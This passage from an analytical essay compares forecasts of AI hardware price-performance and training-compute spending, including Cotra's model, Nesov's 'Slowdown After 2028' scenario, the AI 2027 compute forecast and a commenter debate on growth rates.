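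None of the rows includes the cost of servers, networks or buildings. Including them brings the price to about $55,000 per Blackwell GPU in a new data centre, or 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at FP16. On that basis, Cotra's original figure for 2025 was about five times too low, and her revised figure was about two times too high.

For a forecast to 2050, the growth rate matters more than the starting level. A fivefold error in the starting level equals less than six years of growth at 32% a year. The gap between 32% and 18% annual growth produces a fivefold difference after 15 years, and the difference keeps widening.

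### How well the growth rates did

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's model with trends measured by Epoch AI. Many of his findings also apply to Cotra's model, and Scott Alexander discussed them in Astral Codex Ten in 2026. Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on FLOP per dollar and on how much companies would spend, but they greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, assuming 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. With the measured trends as inputs, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI around 2030.

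Hardware forecasts have held up well, but only over a few years, when moderately different growth rates give similar results. Over five years, annual growth of 32% multiplies FLOP per dollar by 4.0, while 40% multiplies it by 5.4. By 2050, the results would differ by more than a factor of four.

Those years also did not test the baseline, because AI demand was paying for a lot of chip research and raising Nvidia's margin. The measured trends include the one-time gain from tensor cores. Since the V100, FP16 speed per dollar has grown about 29% a year, slightly below Cotra's rate. The superforecasters' forecast of 18% a year covers 2024 to 2050, so it is too early to reject. The improvement from the H100 to the best-value Blackwell chip, at 15% to 23% a year, is consistent with it.

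Alexander also revisits an older criticism from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's whole model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that this is one background assumption among many, and that AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down. His reply works only if AI advances fast. If AI improves only modestly, a forecast to 2050 has to rely on decades of further hardware progress, which makes Nostalgebraist's criticism much stronger.

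Marius Hobbhahn, who also worked on the GPU limits model, objected that Cotra used single, fixed values for quantities such as the time prices take to halve. A range of values that could change over time would have shown more uncertainty. The 7% to 34% implied by the tournament is a rough guide to how wide that range should be.

The tournament's forecasts led to later dates for advanced AI more because of spending than hardware. Cotra's model gives a 46% chance that enough computation will be affordable by 2050, but the chance falls to 20% with the superforecasters' median inputs. The two hardware forecasts for 2050 differ by a factor of seven, while the two spending forecasts differ by a factor of about a thousand.

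### When spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI is not a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Spending on the largest training systems stops growing, and computation then grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. This scenario is close to the baseline, though spending rises a lot before it levels off.

The scenario starts from the computers that train leading models:

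| Year | Chips | Total speed (FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell GPUs | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

Speed grows about 3.55-fold a year, while cost grows 2.35-fold. By 2030 a system on this trend would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable.

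The price-performance estimate is based on the cost of complete systems, including buildings and networks. An H100 costs about $45,000 on this basis, and a Blackwell GPU costs about $55,000 but is 2.5 times as fast at FP16. Speed per dollar therefore doubled in two years, an increase of 42% a year. This is close to the 39% that Epoch AI measured over a longer period, and Nesov rounds the rate to 40%.

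The 42% estimate has the same weakness as other estimates based on a single change of generation. It also uses 2025 prices, and server prices from late 2026 imply a much smaller gain.

From 2022 to 2028, the speed of training systems rises about 2,000-fold. The time needed to repeat that without any growth in spending depends strongly on the hardware rate:

| Growth in price-performance | Years for another 2,000-fold gain | Year reached |
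|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23 | 2051 |
| 32% | 27 | 2055 |
| 25% | 34 | 2062 |
| 18% | 46 | 2074 |

The simplest case is completely flat spending, an assumption Nesov later relaxed in the comments. The biggest network-building projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies were spending three to four times as much each year. If spending followed a similar pattern after an AI slump, the largest training system of 2050 would cost about $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure. Spending would grow by nearly 10% a year, and the second 2,000-fold gain would come sooner, in about 2045. Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s followed by a recovery, not steady growth, and doesn't consider the scenario especially likely.

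Spending shows no sign of levelling off yet. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in computing costs at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

### AI 2027's hardware assumption

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses humans at nearly everything. This is the opposite of the baseline, but the scenario's hardware forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), assumes that chip efficiency keeps growing at its past rate of 35% a year.

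Efficiency here means speed per square millimetre of silicon, not speed per dollar. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, to be six times as fast as the H100 at FP16 by 2027. But each Rubin GPU would contain 2.4 times as much silicon, so the gain for a given area would be 2.5-fold in three years, or 35% a year.

Dean separately projects that the full cost of owning one H100's worth of computing power falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025 and $15,000 in 2027. This also works out to 35% more computation per dollar each year. The 2025 figure is close to the price of the complete systems that Nesov looked at around the same time, which was $22,000 per H100's worth of speed.

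Even in this scenario, Dean expects automated research to raise the efficiency of the average new chip in 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a gain of 9%. His reasons are that hardware improvements keep getting harder and that AI companies would assign most of their automated researchers to other problems. If he is right, a hardware forecast for the next few years depends little on whether AI improves only modestly, apart from the effect of demand on prices.

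The forecast for chip production is further from the baseline. In it, the area of AI chips produced grows 65% a year until 2027, while total spending on AI data centres climbs to $1 trillion. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so TSMC can shift capacity to them from other products for a while. After 2027, Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow production growth to about 25% a year.

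### Counting dollars or counting silicon

A commenter on Nesov's scenario proposed a calculation that starts from silicon instead of dollars:

computation for a training run = speed per mm² × mm² of chips produced × share of chips used × training time

For the late 2020s, the commenter used annual growth of 35% in speed per mm², 65% in production and 50% in the share of chips that go to the largest run. Together, these give about 3.4-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. After the slowdown, the share stops rising, production grows 30% a year and speed per mm² grows 20%. Total computation then grows 56% a year, versus Nesov's 40%.

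These two results look like rival forecasts of hardware progress, but they measure different things:

| Quantity | What it measures | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar spent on a complete data centre | 40% |
| Hardware efficiency | FLOP/s per mm² of silicon | 20% |
| Production | mm² of AI chips made worldwide each year | 30% |
| Production × efficiency | Computing power of each year's new chips | 56% |

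The 56% and 40% figures are comparable only if buyers spend the same amount every year. When Nesov assumed that spending would grow 10% a year, the dollar calculation gave 54% annual growth in computation (1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54), and the two sides agreed that about 55% was plausible for 2028 to 2045.

That agreement assumes that silicon gets cheaper per mm². Price-performance is speed per mm² multiplied by mm² per dollar. If speed per mm² grows 20% a year and price-performance has to grow about 40%, a dollar must buy roughly 17% more silicon every year. But each new foundry process has cost more per wafer, and Nesov also doubted that the cost per unit of area would fall.

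The commenter later gave a more careful estimate, explicitly for a world without human-level AI before 2045. It has speed per mm² growing 25% a year and the amount of silicon a dollar buys growing 10% a year. The 10% comes from manufacturing getting about 5% cheaper each year and a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin falls. Together, these rates make speed per dollar grow about 38% a year, which the commenter rounds to 40%.

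Nesov replied that Nvidia's margin is only about a quarter of the cost of a data centre. Removing all of it would therefore give a one-time gain of 1.33-fold, not fourfold, which is less than 2% a year over 17 years. The next table starts from the commenter's estimate and adds one correction at a time. It assumes that the rest of the data centre gets cheaper at the same rate as the chips.

| Assumptions | Growth in price-performance |
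|---|---|
| The commenter's estimate | 38% |
| Margin is a quarter of the total cost | 33% |
| Transistor density grows 7% a year, as TSMC's plans imply, and chip design adds 10% | 26% |
| Manufacturing cost per mm² stops falling | 20% |

Nesov defends 40% mainly by pointing to the length of the historical record. He argues that Moore's law was probably always a series of one-time gains, each of which looked unrepeatable to people who knew about it. Predicting the next gain was hard even while the trend continued. This is a fair warning against subtracting every known one-off gain from the past trend without allowing for future surprises. But some gains, such as those from shorter number formats, do have a limit, and the older trend also benefited from Dennard scaling, which nothing has replaced.

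Another commenter objected that if AI spending levels off, chip research may level off too, and hardware gains could then fall to almost nothing. Nesov answered that chip research takes many years to produce results, so the heavy spending of the 2020s could still support progress in the 2030s, and that wider use of AI would probably keep sales growing slowly.

With completely flat research effort, the research model used earlier lowers Nesov's 40% growth to an average of about 29% over the first ten years and 23% over twenty. "Almost nothing" is therefore too pessimistic for that period, but level spending on chips and 40% growth can't both last long in his scenario unless chip companies find another way to pay for more research.
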